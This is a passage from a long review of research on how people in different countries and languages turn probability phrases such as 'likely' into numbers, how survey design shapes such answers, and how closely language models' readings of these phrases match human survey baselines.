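In 2014, David Budescu and three colleagues published the largest international comparison, which tested the IPCC's probability phrases on about 11,000 respondents in 25 samples from 24 countries. Local collaborators translated the survey, then translated it back into English to check it. Respondents read eight sentences from IPCC reports, two each for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors meant, and the lowest and highest it could be.

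Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, says that people in every sample took the IPCC's sentences to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For example, the IPCC called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent, which officially means a chance above 90%. The vast majority of respondents put the chance at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

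Some respondents, chosen at random, could look up the official meanings in a separate table. The others saw the official range printed in the sentence, right after the phrase. The last two columns show how many best estimates fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Official meaning | With a separate table | With the range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
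| "Unlikely" | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| "Likely" | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| "Very likely" | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

The two extreme phrases have low scores partly because their official ranges are only ten points wide. But even when the sentence gave the chance as greater than 90%, most people answered with a lower number. Neither a poor translation nor an unfamiliar word can explain that. These respondents may have been reporting how likely they themselves thought the event was, regardless of the chance stated in the sentence.

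People who read the sentences in the original English did no better. With the separate table, the four match rates average 27%. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, gives the same average for the British sample and 25% for the Australian one. (The interval printed beside the Australian figure, 29% to 38%, doesn't include 25%. It is probably a misprint, because Budescu gives 26% for the two countries together.) So translation probably isn't the main reason people read these sentences as closer to 50%.

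The countries may have given different numbers even though their answers shared a direction. For example, "very likely" could average 60% in one country and 75% in another, and both would be too close to 50%. Budescu also reports that answers in different languages became more similar when the sentences included the ranges, so they must have differed somewhat without the ranges.

### "Likely" in London and Jinan

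Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation*, compared Britain and China more closely. They asked about seven IPCC phrases without any climate statement or official range, using the IPCC's own Chinese translations from its 2007 report. Their first study had 110 psychology students at University College London and 84 at Shandong Normal University. The groups were well matched, each with a median age of 19 and about one man for every five women. For the second study, they approached 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in Jinan's Quancheng Park.

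The official Chinese translation of the report mistranslated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng*, which means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave the Chinese phrase a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues noticed the mistake and used a better translation in their comparisons. Otherwise, they might have concluded that Chinese readers understand "unlikely" as a much lower probability than British readers do.

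A less obvious problem of the same kind may explain their main result, that the Chinese answers for high-probability phrases were far below the official definitions.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median, Chinese students | Median, Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Virtually certain" | Above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| "Very likely" | Above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| "Likely" | Above 66% | 50% | 50% |

The Chinese respondents' median for "likely" was the same as for "about as likely as not". The Chinese report translates "likely" as *kěnéng*, and the *bù* in *bù kěnéng* means "not". If "not *kěnéng*" means "impossible", then *kěnéng* should mean something close to "possible", which English speakers also put at about 50%. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work by Lau and Ranyard in which Chinese speakers used *kěnéng* for probabilities anywhere from 20% to 95%, which would fit "possible" much better than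 "likely". The Chinese respondents may therefore have agreed with English speakers about "possible" and only appeared to disagree about "likely".

Harris and colleagues don't try to separate translation from culture. They accept that better translations may exist but doubt they would be easy to find, because Lau and Ranyard's Chinese speakers produced fewer probability phrases than the English speakers did. A translator who needs phrases for seven distinct levels of likelihood may not find seven familiar ones.

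The Chinese students also disagreed more with one another. Their interquartile ranges averaged 26 points, compared with 13 for the British students. Only 6% of them put all seven phrases in the official order without ties, compared with 37% of the British students. Among the people surveyed in parks, the figures were 9% and 20%. The ordering results aren't independent evidence of a cultural difference, because the translation made it natural to type 50 for both "likely" and "about as likely as not", and anyone who did so had a tie.

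### A preference for the middle of the scale

People in different countries may also use response scales differently. If Chinese respondents tended to avoid extreme numbers, their answers would be closer to 50% whatever the phrases meant to them. The Chinese students' answers were indeed closer to 50% for every phrase except the one that means an even chance.

A general habit of answering near the middle of the scale would affect all phrases in a similar way. If someone who would otherwise answer 70 for "likely" and 95 for "virtually certain" halved the distance of each answer from 50, the answers would become 60 and 72.5. The Chinese students' medians were instead 50 for "likely", exactly the midpoint, and 86.5 for "virtually certain". Half of these students also typed 0 for the mistranslated "unlikely", which people who avoid the ends of a scale would be reluctant to do.

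In the parks, the British answers for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" were closer to the middle. The researchers overheard one participant in London say she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded like a very positive word. A preference for middling answers may still have contributed, but the choice of words explains more of the pattern.

### The kind of person in the sample

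Harris and colleagues also calculated how far, on average, people's answers were from 50%, leaving out the even-chance phrase. The British students' answers were 32 points away and the Chinese students' were 20. Among park visitors, the British answers were 24 points away and the Chinese answers were 19. The two British groups therefore differed by 8 points, more than the 5-point difference between the British and Chinese park visitors.

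Comparing British students with Chinese park visitors would have shown a gap of 13 points, while comparing British park visitors with Chinese students would have shown a gap of less than 5. Both gaps are between Britain and China, and they differ mostly because of who took part. The setting may also have mattered, since the students used computers and the park visitors filled in paper booklets.

The Chinese visitors were also older than the British, at 35 on average compared with 27, and more of them had a degree (83% compared with 54%). When Harris and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and education, the difference in distance from 50% was no longer statistically significant, although the differences between individual phrases remained. A lack of education is unlikely to explain the Chinese results, because the more educated group matched the official meanings less often.

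Other surveys also suggest that people who speak the same language answer differently depending on how researchers recruit them. Ho and colleagues surveyed about 350 Americans, with an average age of 46, on what four of the IPCC's phrases meant on their own. The number that best separated their answers for "likely" from their answers for "very likely" was 65% by one method and 75% by another. In Kucharski's CAPphrase quiz, the median for "likely" itself was 75%, which is at or above that boundary, so the Americans seem to have given lower numbers than the people who chose to take the quiz. However, the Americans had also read the climate sentences, which may have affected their answers.

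Answers can also differ by political party within a country. Brooks (2015), in *Bilingual Decision Making*, reports that in an earlier American survey by Budescu and colleagues, people who identified strongly as Democrats gave higher probabilities for all four phrases than people who identified strongly as Republicans. If supporters of one party were more willing to answer surveys in one country than in another, some of this political difference would look like a difference between the countries.

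### Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians

Comparisons between English-speaking countries avoid the problem of translation, and CAPphrase has the most data for them. In Kucharski's regression model, Americans' estimates for the same phrase were about 1.03 times as high as British respondents'.

If the 1.03 multiplier applies to probabilities, Americans would put a phrase at about 72% when British participants put it at 70%. The multiplier can't apply this way across the whole scale, because it would turn 98% into 101%. Kucharski used a beta regression, a model for quantities between 0 and 1 that usually multiplies the odds instead of the probability. If the 1.03 refers to odds, 70% becomes only 70.6%, because odds of 70 to 30 become 72.1 to 30.

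The difference is therefore at most two points, on a scale that most people use in steps of five or ten. If just two in five or so Americans answered 75 instead of 70, their average would rise by that much. The age difference in CAPphrase is about as large. People aged 55 to 64 gave estimates 0.97 times those of people aged 35 to 44. Estimates also varied somewhat with education. Kucharski points out that many differences are statistically significant in a data set this large, and questions whether a multiplier of 1.03 matters in practice.

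The British and American participants had all chosen to take the same quiz, so they were probably more alike than Britons and Americans in general. That makes the comparison a good test of nationality by itself, but random samples of the two populations could differ more.

Ho and colleagues also compared 34 intelligence analysts from Canada with 27 from Britain. The table shows where the analysts' membership functions peaked on average.

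| Phrase | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|
| "Remote chance" | 28.0% | 16.8% |
| "Unlikely" | 36.5% | 28.3% |
| "Likely" | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| "Probably" | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| "Very likely" | 86.0% | 82.9% |
| "Almost certainly" | 88.1% | 88.6% |

The two groups' averages were within four points of each other on the high-probability phrases. They differed more on the low-probability phrases, but answers also varied more within each group. For "remote chance", the standard deviation was 32 points among the Canadians and 18 among the British. With so few people and so much variation, an 11-point gap could easily be due to chance. An average of 28% for "remote chance" is surprisingly high for people training as intelligence officers, and a few may have misread the phrase or the scale.

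Ho and colleagues calculated ranges from the Americans' answers. These ranges fitted the British and Australian answers to the climate sentences better than the IPCC's ranges did, with match rates of 40% or more, but more than half of the answers still fell outside them. Much of the mismatch probably arose because the Americans judged the phrases without any context, while the British and Australian respondents read them in sentences.

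### English as a second language

If the gap between London and Jinan comes mainly from translation, it should shrink when everyone answers in English. Salleh, Gardner and colleagues, in *The Interpretation Of In Context Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked accounting students at British universities about ten phrases from accounting standards. Some were native Chinese speakers and others native English speakers, but all read the same survey in English. Native language and culture were not significant factors in their answers.

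This fits the translation explanation but doesn't prove it. Chinese students who go to university in Britain have unusually good English and hear it every day, so they may have learned how British people use these phrases. Salleh and colleagues suggest comparing them with Chinese students in China. If those students also answered in English and gave different numbers from the British, translation could not explain the difference.

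Another way to isolate the effect of language is to ask the same people in two languages. *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects* (2025) asked 229 Polish speakers with good English to give a probability for each of 29 phrases in both languages. They used a slider that didn't display the number, which stopped them from rounding. The answers differed significantly between the languages for 13 of the phrases, but sometimes the English phrase got the higher number and sometimes the Polish one did. The average difference was only 2 points.

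So answering in a foreign language doesn't by itself raise or lower the numbers people give. The result is weaker evidence about whether Polish and English speakers agree, because someone who learned "likely" as the translation of a Polish word may give the Polish word's number for both, which a person who speaks only English can't do.

Brooks compared 34 native speakers of English, nearly all students on an American composition course, with 146 learners of English at the same university. Most of the learners spoke Arabic, Portuguese or Spanish. For "likely" shown without a sentence, the native speakers averaged 69% and the learners 64%. For "unlikely", the averages were 14% and 21%, the largest gap among the ten phrases. The learners' averages were closer to 50% than the native speakers' for nine of the ten. The learners may have been less sure what the phrases meant, or a few may have misunderstood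 some phrases completely, which would also pull the averages towards 50%.

These gaps are small compared with the disagreement inside each group. The standard deviation for "likely" was about 20 points among the native speakers and 19 among the learners. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen native speaker would give a higher number than a randomly chosen learner only about 57% of the time. Brooks also put the phrases into sentences about jogging and checking Facebook, but those results are unusable because the tables show the learners giving higher numbers for every phrase, while the discussion describes the native speakers as giving the higher ones.

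Mauboussin and Mauboussin also found no meaningful difference between native and non-native speakers in their online survey, except on "slam dunk", a basketball term for something that is sure to succeed, which native speakers put at 93% on average. People learn "likely" early and meet it often, but they could speak good English for years without coming across a phrase from an American sport.

### India and other gaps in the data

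Very little of this evidence comes from India, although Indians write a large amount of the English on the internet. None of the 21 studies in Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis took place in India, Africa or South America, while ten included Americans. The CAPphrase quiz was open to anyone online, but *Do Americans agree with others about what is "likely"?*, an interactive chart of its results, compares the United States only with Britain, Ireland, Canada, Norway, New Zealand, Australia and Germany. Presumably too few people from other countries took the quiz.

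Research on second-language speakers is a poor substitute for studies of English speakers in countries like India. Many Indians use English every day at school or work although it isn't their first language, so they have little in common with someone taking a language course in Arizona. The learners in Brooks's study will probably sound more like Americans as their English improves. But people in India learn English largely from other Indians, so if they use a phrase differently from Americans, there is no reason to expect that difference to disappear with practice. The same applies to Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines.

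The closest available evidence is from Malaysia, where English is also widely used. Vogel and colleagues describe a study by Chee (2006) in which British, Greek and Malaysian respondents ranked 23 expressions in much the same order, but the numbers they gave differed considerably between groups. We therefore can't assume that every group of English users will be as close to the Americans as the British are. An Indian survey might find a gap of two points or of fifteen, and nothing published so far makes either result unlikely.

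### Are individual differences larger?

Harris and colleagues' figures suggest that nationality is a poor guide to how any one person will answer, even though their study found some of the largest national differences. Country accounted for 6% of the variation in the students' overall averages and 12% in the parks. The rest was disagreement between people from the same country. The argument that nationality is a major distortion rests mainly on China and Malaysia.

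Those percentages make the effect of country look smaller than it was. If one group gives lower numbers for "likely" and higher numbers for "unlikely", the two differences cancel out in each person's average. Distance from 50% is a fairer measure because both differences count in the same direction. The published test results imply that country explained about 15% of the variation in distance from 50% among the students, and 3% in the parks. Most of the variation was between individuals.

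Individual differences therefore matter more than nationality when a writer wonders how one particular reader will understand "likely", at least if both use the same language. But a human baseline for an AI model is usually an average, in which individual differences largely cancel out. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 400 people's answers has a standard error of only 1 point. A difference shared by everyone in the sample doesn't shrink, however many people take part.

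Americans and Britons differ by only two points, so either group is a reasonable baseline for the other. The choice of baseline matters more for Chinese. A model's answer of 50% for *kěnéng* exactly matches the median in both of Harris and colleagues' Chinese samples, but a researcher who compared it with the CAPphrase median for "likely" would find it 25 points too low.

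## Do words that are not about probability show the same effects?

Probability phrases are unusual because they have a natural numerical scale, from 0% for impossible to 100% for certain, so researchers can ask people what number a phrase means. The scale for "often" is less obvious, and "furniture" and "penguin" have none. Studies of these words can therefore help separate the effects of asking about meaning from the effects of asking for a number.

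### "Often" and the scale on offer

Someone who often has headaches may have two a week, while a volcano that often erupts may erupt once in ten years. In *Sometimes Frequently Means Seldom* (1974), Pepper and Prytulak found that people gave frequency words lower numbers when they expected the event to be rare. The weather forecasters did the same with "a chance" in medical statements. "Many" seems to work this way too, since twelve people would be many for dinner in a small flat but not for the crowd at a football match.

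Survey designers can avoid vague words by asking for the number itself, but then the answer depends on which numbers they offer. In *Response scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. Some were given a low scale, which rose in half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The others were given a high scale, which ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". Both scales allowed everyone to answer truthfully and separated people who watched more than two and a half hours from people who watched less. Yet 16% of people given the low scale reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% of those given the high scale.

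Schwarz et al. (1991) explain that people treat the scale as information about everyone else, assuming that the middle is typical and the ends are unusual. Few people know exactly how much television they watch, so someone who feels average will choose an answer near the middle. That is between one and two hours on the low scale, and between three and four on the high one. Schwarz et al. (1990) compare a survey interview to an ongoing conversation, in which respondents use clues such as the answer options to work out what the interviewer wants to know.

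People who had seen the low scale also said afterwards that television played a larger part in their leisure time, presumably because the scale made their viewing look heavy. If "often" means "more than is usual", a scale that changes people's idea of what is usual should change when they use the word.

The original experiment was small, but its result held up when a large project retested 13 effects, including this one, in dozens of samples (Klein et al.). According to *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, whether an effect appeared again depended more on the effect itself than on the sample or setting.

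The standard translation task avoids this problem because its scale always runs from 0% to 100%, and the ends mean the same to everyone. The problem would return if a researcher offered only part of the scale. For example, a range of 50% to 100% for "likely" would suggest to people that 75% was a typical answer.

### What counts as furniture?

The US government surveys behind the inflation and unemployment figures use everyday words with official definitions. "Household furniture", for instance, includes footstools and room dividers but not lamps. In the strictest kind of interview, the interviewer reads out the question and refuses to explain it. If someone asks whether a lamp counts, the interviewer says something like "whatever it means to you". People may therefore understand the same question differently.

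*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) reports a laboratory test in which 55 professional interviewers telephoned 109 people. The respondents answered 12 questions about fictional people, using documents such as receipts and floor plans, so the researchers knew which answers fitted the official definitions. Half of the cases were easy to classify and half were harder. For example, a babysitter who works for one family clearly has one job, but one who works for several families might seem to have several jobs, even though the official definition counts them as one.

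Some interviewers could explain the words freely, whether or not the respondent asked. A smaller study used the same questions and cases with 11 other interviewers, who worked as they normally did.

| Interview | Correct in plain cases | Correct in awkward cases | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | Nearly all | 27% | 3.4 minutes |
| Interviewers' usual practice | 98% | 36% | 4.3 minutes |
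| Free explanations | Nearly all | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

Most of the questions were yes-or-no, and a score of 27% is worse than guessing would achieve on such a question, so confusion alone doesn't explain it. Many respondents probably shared a meaning that differed from the government's, such as one that counts lamps as furniture. "Correct" here means only that an answer fits a definition somebody chose, much as Kent chose his ranges for "probable".

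People also didn't always notice that they needed help. When interviewers were allowed to explain, respondents asked for an explanation in 47% of the awkward cases. Accuracy was higher when interviewers also explained without being asked.

The researchers made half the laboratory cases awkward on purpose, so the results can't show how often such cases occur in real life. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore asked 227 Americans about their own homes and purchases. Everyone first had a strict interview. About a week later, half had another strict interview and half had one in which the interviewer could explain the words. People changed 11.0% of their answers in the second strict interview and 21.8% in the interview with explanations.

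The respondents also listed the purchases behind each "yes". In the first interview, 57% of these purchases fitted the official definitions. The figure was still 57% when the second interview was strict, but rose to 95% when interviewers could give explanations. People had counted appliances and televisions as furniture, and beer and wine as "whiskey or other liquors". The interviewers who could explain had also warned people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own, so part of the improvement may come from the warning.

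Interviewers who are free to explain questions might each push people towards different answers. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Explanations improved the answers there too, and differences between interviewers rarely grew by much.

### A hundred cigarettes

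Health surveys in the United States ask, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" When DeMaio (1992) tested the question in 21 interviews, nobody had difficulty answering it, but they may have understood it differently. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) describes a later study in which 54% of people counted a cigarette as smoked after a single puff, while 23% counted only those they had finished. Across the 37 concepts in that study, only 51% of respondents chose the most common interpretation.

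Disagreement about a word doesn't always change the answer. Someone who has smoked a pack a day for years will say yes to having smoked 100 cigarettes on any interpretation. But someone who has finished 80 cigarettes and taken a puff or two from another 40 has smoked either 80 or 120, depending on whether the puffs count. To see how often this matters, Schober et al. (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, gave people standard definitions after a survey and then asked the questions again. In 131 interviews, 12% of respondents changed their answer about the 100 cigarettes. Explanations during the interview helped less reliably than in the furniture experiments, and some seemed to make people's understanding worse.

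A US health survey now deals with the problem by showing people a card that, according to the questionnaire in CDC's *Smoking and Tobacco Use*, lists the products to include and leave out. The card settles what counts as a cigarette, but not necessarily how much of one a person has to smoke for it to count.

### How many concepts of a penguin?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people agree about a word like "penguin", which has a clear dictionary definition and no competing official one. They used ten animals and ten American politicians. In the first experiment, each of 1,799 people judged one animal or politician. For every pair of the other nine, they chose which was more similar to it, such as whether a chicken or a whale is more like a penguin. Everyone made these 36 choices twice. People repeated their earlier choice 88% of the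 time, so they weren't answering at random.

To estimate how many variants of a concept people held, Marti and colleagues used a statistical method called a Chinese restaurant process to sort people into groups, with each group counted as one variant. Before the answers are taken into account, larger groups are more likely to gain the next person. If nine people form a group of six and a group of three, the tenth joins the larger group with probability 6/10, joins the smaller with probability 3/10 and starts a new group with probability 1/10. The method then combines these starting probabilities with how well each person's choices match those of each group. It allows for people sometimes contradicting themselves, so a single different choice isn't enough to create a new group.

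Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 variants for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. About 90 people judged each word, and the starting odds alone would give about five groups on average for that many people (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/90 is about 5.1), so a count of five is not very striking on its own. But the ranges were similar when the researchers removed the preference for fewer groups, so the starting odds don't explain the result.

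A sample will miss rare variants, so Marti and colleagues also used a formula from ecology that estimates how many species a survey has missed. Its basic form adds about f₁² / 2f₂ to the observed number, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If a sample has ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the formula adds four, for a total of 14. If only one group had two members, the total would be 18. The result therefore depends heavily on a few people with unusual answers. The estimates ran from about 5 to 50, and Marti and colleagues summarize their findings as at least 10 to 30 variants.

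How often two people share a variant depends on how common each variant is, as well as on how many there are. If ten variants are equally common, two people chosen at random share one 10% of the time. If 80% of people hold one variant and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, the chance is about 64%. Marti and colleagues estimate that chance at 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Kidd gives about 12% for "penguin", slightly below the paper's range for animals.

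In the second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and 1,000 others said whether each adjective applied. The method found 6 to 11 variants for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. These numbers are reassuringly similar to those from the first experiment, which used a very different task.

### Would other questions give another number?

The number of concepts found still depends on the questions. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. With only the questions about feathers and slipperiness, researchers would find a single concept of a seal. Marti and colleagues expect that more questions, or more borderline ones, could reveal more variants of a concept.

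In an earlier study, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (2019), Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd had already asked 104 people to classify borderline cases such as dusk (day or night?) and a 17-year-old (adult or child?). They chose the cases to produce as much disagreement as possible, yet found only about five variants per word. The estimate grew slowly with the number of people but hardly changed as they added cases. The later study, which used more people, more questions per word and different words, found more variants, so neither number is a fixed property of a word.

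Some people may give different answers even though they mean the same thing by the word being tested. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who argue over whether seals are graceful may mean different things by "graceful". Kidd mentions that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, but someone who has never lifted a penguin can be wrong about its weight and still mean the same animal. The experiments on "Gödel" illustrate the same point for names. In the 2019 cases, participants also had to classify "A murderer is killed" as justice or injustice. Two people could disagree about that because of their views on punishment, even if they understood "justice" the same way.

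Duan and Lupyan found that some differences between people come from general habits of judging similarity. Asked whether a train is more like a motorcycle or a platform, some people choose the thing of the same kind and others choose the thing found in the same place. In a test with 80 people, those who preferred the same kind for animals also tended to do so for objects, with a correlation of 0.33. Part of what looks like a personal concept of "penguin" is therefore a habit that people apply to many other words. The habit can still affect communication. In a game where one person gave three clues to a word and another tried to guess it, pairs with similar habits did better, but mainly when both tended to group things by kind.

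The count could also be too low. *Avoiding Conflict* points out that people can give the same answers in a similarity task and still have different concepts. The range of 10 to 30 is good evidence that people associate different things with common nouns, but much weaker evidence about how many meanings those nouns have.

### Clear cases and unclear ones

People could disagree because a case is hard to classify or because their concepts differ. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues used cartoon faces to try to separate these causes. They had 253 people adjust features such as the mouth and eyebrows to make the faces look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then used sliders to rate how well words such as "happy" and "sad" described the faces.

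As expected, people disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces showed a positive or a negative emotion. But they disagreed more about how well "happy" fitted the clearly happy faces than about how well it fitted the ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues had adjusted the ratings for how each person tended to use the slider, so a general tendency to give high or low ratings doesn't explain this.

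The furniture experiments seem to show the opposite, because people agreed almost perfectly about clear cases. The difference probably comes from the answer format. People mostly answered the furniture questions with a yes or no, but used the sliders to indicate a degree. People can all agree that a face is happy and still place it at different points on a scale. Similarly, almost everyone puts "likely" above 50%, but their exact numbers vary.

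### Expecting others to agree

Marti and colleagues also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others would make the same choice. They guessed about two thirds over most of the range of actual agreement. Even people whose choice almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority. Guesses rose when actual agreement exceeded about 80%, so participants weren't ignoring the question. The 2019 study found the same tendency for all its words, including "sun" and "ceiling".

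If everyone guesses that two thirds of people share their answer, those with the rarest answers will make the largest errors. The finding is therefore mainly that people can't tell which of their answers are unusual, rather than that they greatly overestimate agreement in general. This would explain why nobody in DeMaio's interviews found the cigarette question difficult. It may also explain how Kent's colleagues could all approve "serious possibility" without noticing how widely their odds differed.

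### Which effects need a numerical scale?

Some of the effects found with probability phrases are very unlikely to occur without numbers. People can't round their answer to a yes-or-no question about a lamp, or choose 50 because they don't know. The effect of the television scale also depends on a range of amounts whose middle looks typical.

Other effects occur without a scale. People's expectations about an event change the meaning of "frequently" as well as "a chance". People also disagree about cigarettes and penguins without giving a percentage for either, and they fail to notice the disagreement, as they do with probability words. None of these studies tested directionality, the difference between "unlikely" and "a small chance", so it is unclear how far directionality extends to other words.

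A human baseline that used yes-or-no questions instead of percentages would therefore still be subject to elicitation effects, because the results would depend on the choice of cases. With no explanations, the same respondents matched the official definitions in nearly all of the plain cases but only 27% of the awkward ones, so a researcher could make a word look well or badly understood by changing the mix. The same problem could arise with "truthfulness" or any other word that people use to rate AI models' answers.

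## How closely do AI models match people, and how much of the gap comes from the survey?

Since 2024, three studies have given language models a version of the translation task and compared the models' percentages with people's. The larger models usually came within about 10 points of people's answers. Some gaps were wider, including a 15-point gap for "likely" that drew news coverage. In two of the studies, people and models answered different questions, which could account for much of the difference, but other gaps remain even when both get the same question.

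### GPT-4 and the 123 respondents

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested five models that are now largely outdated: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models from Meta, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, which was trained mostly on Chinese text. They compared the models with Fagen-Ulmschneider's 2019 survey of 123 social media contacts. They put each of the survey's 17 phrases into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us", then asked the model, "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?"

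GPT-4's answers differed significantly from the respondents' on 12 of the 17 phrases. The medians were 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 points apart for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". They were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-3.5, though older and weaker, differed significantly on 11 phrases, and its answers were generally closer to people's.

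The people probably had different events in mind from those in the sentences given to the models. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* reports 123 people's answers but not the exact question they were asked. In a similar dataset, the university's *Perception of Probability Words Dataset*, 75 students judged sentences about whether it would rain tomorrow, so the 123 may also have read about rain, or they may have seen the phrases alone. The models' sentences were about other events, many of which usually happen, such as a film festival attracting a large audience or a museum getting crowded at weekends.

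People's answers often look like an average of the word's meaning and how common the event is. Suppose a model takes "likely" to mean 70%, thinks 90% of film festivals attract a large audience, and weights the two equally. It will answer 80%, which looks 10 points too high even though the model and the respondents agree on what the word means. The question's wording encourages this kind of answer by asking how probable the model thinks the event is, not what the speaker meant.

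Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have raised "about even" from 50% to 70%, and GPT-4's median for that phrase was 50%. Perhaps "about even" is an exception because it almost literally means 50%. Researchers could test this by removing the phrases from the sentences and asking the model how likely the events are.

### One respondent and 15 sentences

For each phrase, Tang and colleagues compared 123 human answers with 15 from GPT-4, one for each sentence. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0, so asking again would mostly have produced the same numbers. The variation in the human answers therefore shows how much people differ from one another, while the variation in GPT-4's shows how much one respondent's answer changes from sentence to sentence.

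The significance test treats both sets as ordinary samples. Its result means that GPT-4 and these people answered these particular sentences differently. Adding 15 more sentences about popular events would make the result look stronger without adding a second respondent.

The choice of sentences also complicates a finding about gender. Tang and colleagues wrote ten sentences that began with "she" or "he". The GPT models' answers to these varied less than people's, and were sometimes all the same number. But the gendered sentences describe personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones are mostly about things like festivals and museums, so either the subject matter or the pronoun could explain the difference. The researchers found almost no difference between the "she" and "he" sentences.

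### "80% versus 65%"

Kejriwal (2026) presented the study to a wider public in the article *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, which Fortune republished. According to the full headline, chatbots mean 80% when they say "likely" but humans hear 65%. In the article, these figures are only an example of what "might" happen.

The survey's median for "likely" was 70%. The figure of 65% is the lower quartile, so about three quarters of the respondents gave 65% or more. If GPT-4 erred in the direction that Ballon describes in the university news release *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, its median must have been 85%, 15 points above the survey's. The headline therefore has the size of the gap right, but both of its figures are about five points too low. GPT-4's answer would be only 10 points above the median of 75% in Kucharski's much larger quiz.

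The headline also mixes up reading and writing. GPT-4 gave a number for "likely" in a sentence someone else wrote. That number doesn't show how sure the model is when it writes the word itself.

### Chinese prompts and English-speaking respondents

Tang and colleagues also translated the 15 neutral sentences into Chinese and gave them to ERNIE 4.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All their human data came from the English-language survey, so they compared ERNIE's answers to Chinese sentences with the same 123 people's answers to English phrases. ERNIE's answers differed significantly on 12 phrases. This could come from the model, the translation, or a real difference between Chinese and English speakers, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

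The largest difference looks like a translation problem. For "we doubt", ERNIE's median was 40 points from the human median. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved GPT-4's median for the same phrase by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". If the translated prompts used it, the models may have processed the phrase as "we suspect it will happen", which would get a much higher number.

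An example in the paper shows how easily a phrase can change in translation. The paper lists the Chinese phrase as *kěnéng*, but the prompt printed beside it uses *hěn kěnéng*, which adds the word for "very". Chinese students in an earlier survey took *kěnéng* alone to mean a 50% chance, so the extra word could matter a lot.

Tang and colleagues could have included a comparison with Chinese speakers. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) had already studied how speakers of five languages, including Mandarin, describe probabilities shown as grids of small icons. But that task starts from a picture instead of a phrase, so Tang and colleagues would have had to change their method to match it.

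### A survey designed for the comparison

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by running their own survey. They showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable the statement was from the speaker's point of view. Nobody can check whether Maria's boss has two pets, so the answer should depend mainly on the phrase. Each person judged 14 phrases twice, in steps of five points. Ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, then answered similar questions about the same statements.

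Belem and colleagues gave each answer a score equal to the percentage of human answers that matched it exactly. If 30% of the human answers for "likely" were 70, a model's answer of 70 would score 30. They also calculated how far each model's average for a phrase was from the human average.

| Respondent | Agreement score | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common human answer | 27.6 | Not given |
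| Gemini | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 5.6 |
| Individual people, on average | 17.6 | 8.9 |
| OLMo (7B) | 11.1 | 21.4 |
| Gemma (2B) | 8.1 | 20.2 |

Seven of the ten models agreed with the human answers significantly better than individual people did, but this doesn't mean that they understood the phrases better. Respondents score higher when they give more common answers, so a model can outscore the average person by always giving the most common one. Suppose 40% of people answer 70, 30% answer 65 and 30% answer 75. A model that always answers 70 scores 40, but the average person scores 34, because most people give one of the less common answers.

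The average errors are easier to interpret. Across 14 phrases, GPT-4's averages differed from people's by less than five points on average, much closer than its 10- and 15-point gaps in Tang and colleagues' study would suggest. Some of the improvement probably comes from asking people and models the same question. But an average can hide a large gap on one phrase, and the two studies used different lists of phrases, so the figures don't prove that the 15-point gap for "likely" came from how the question was asked.

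### Statements the model can check

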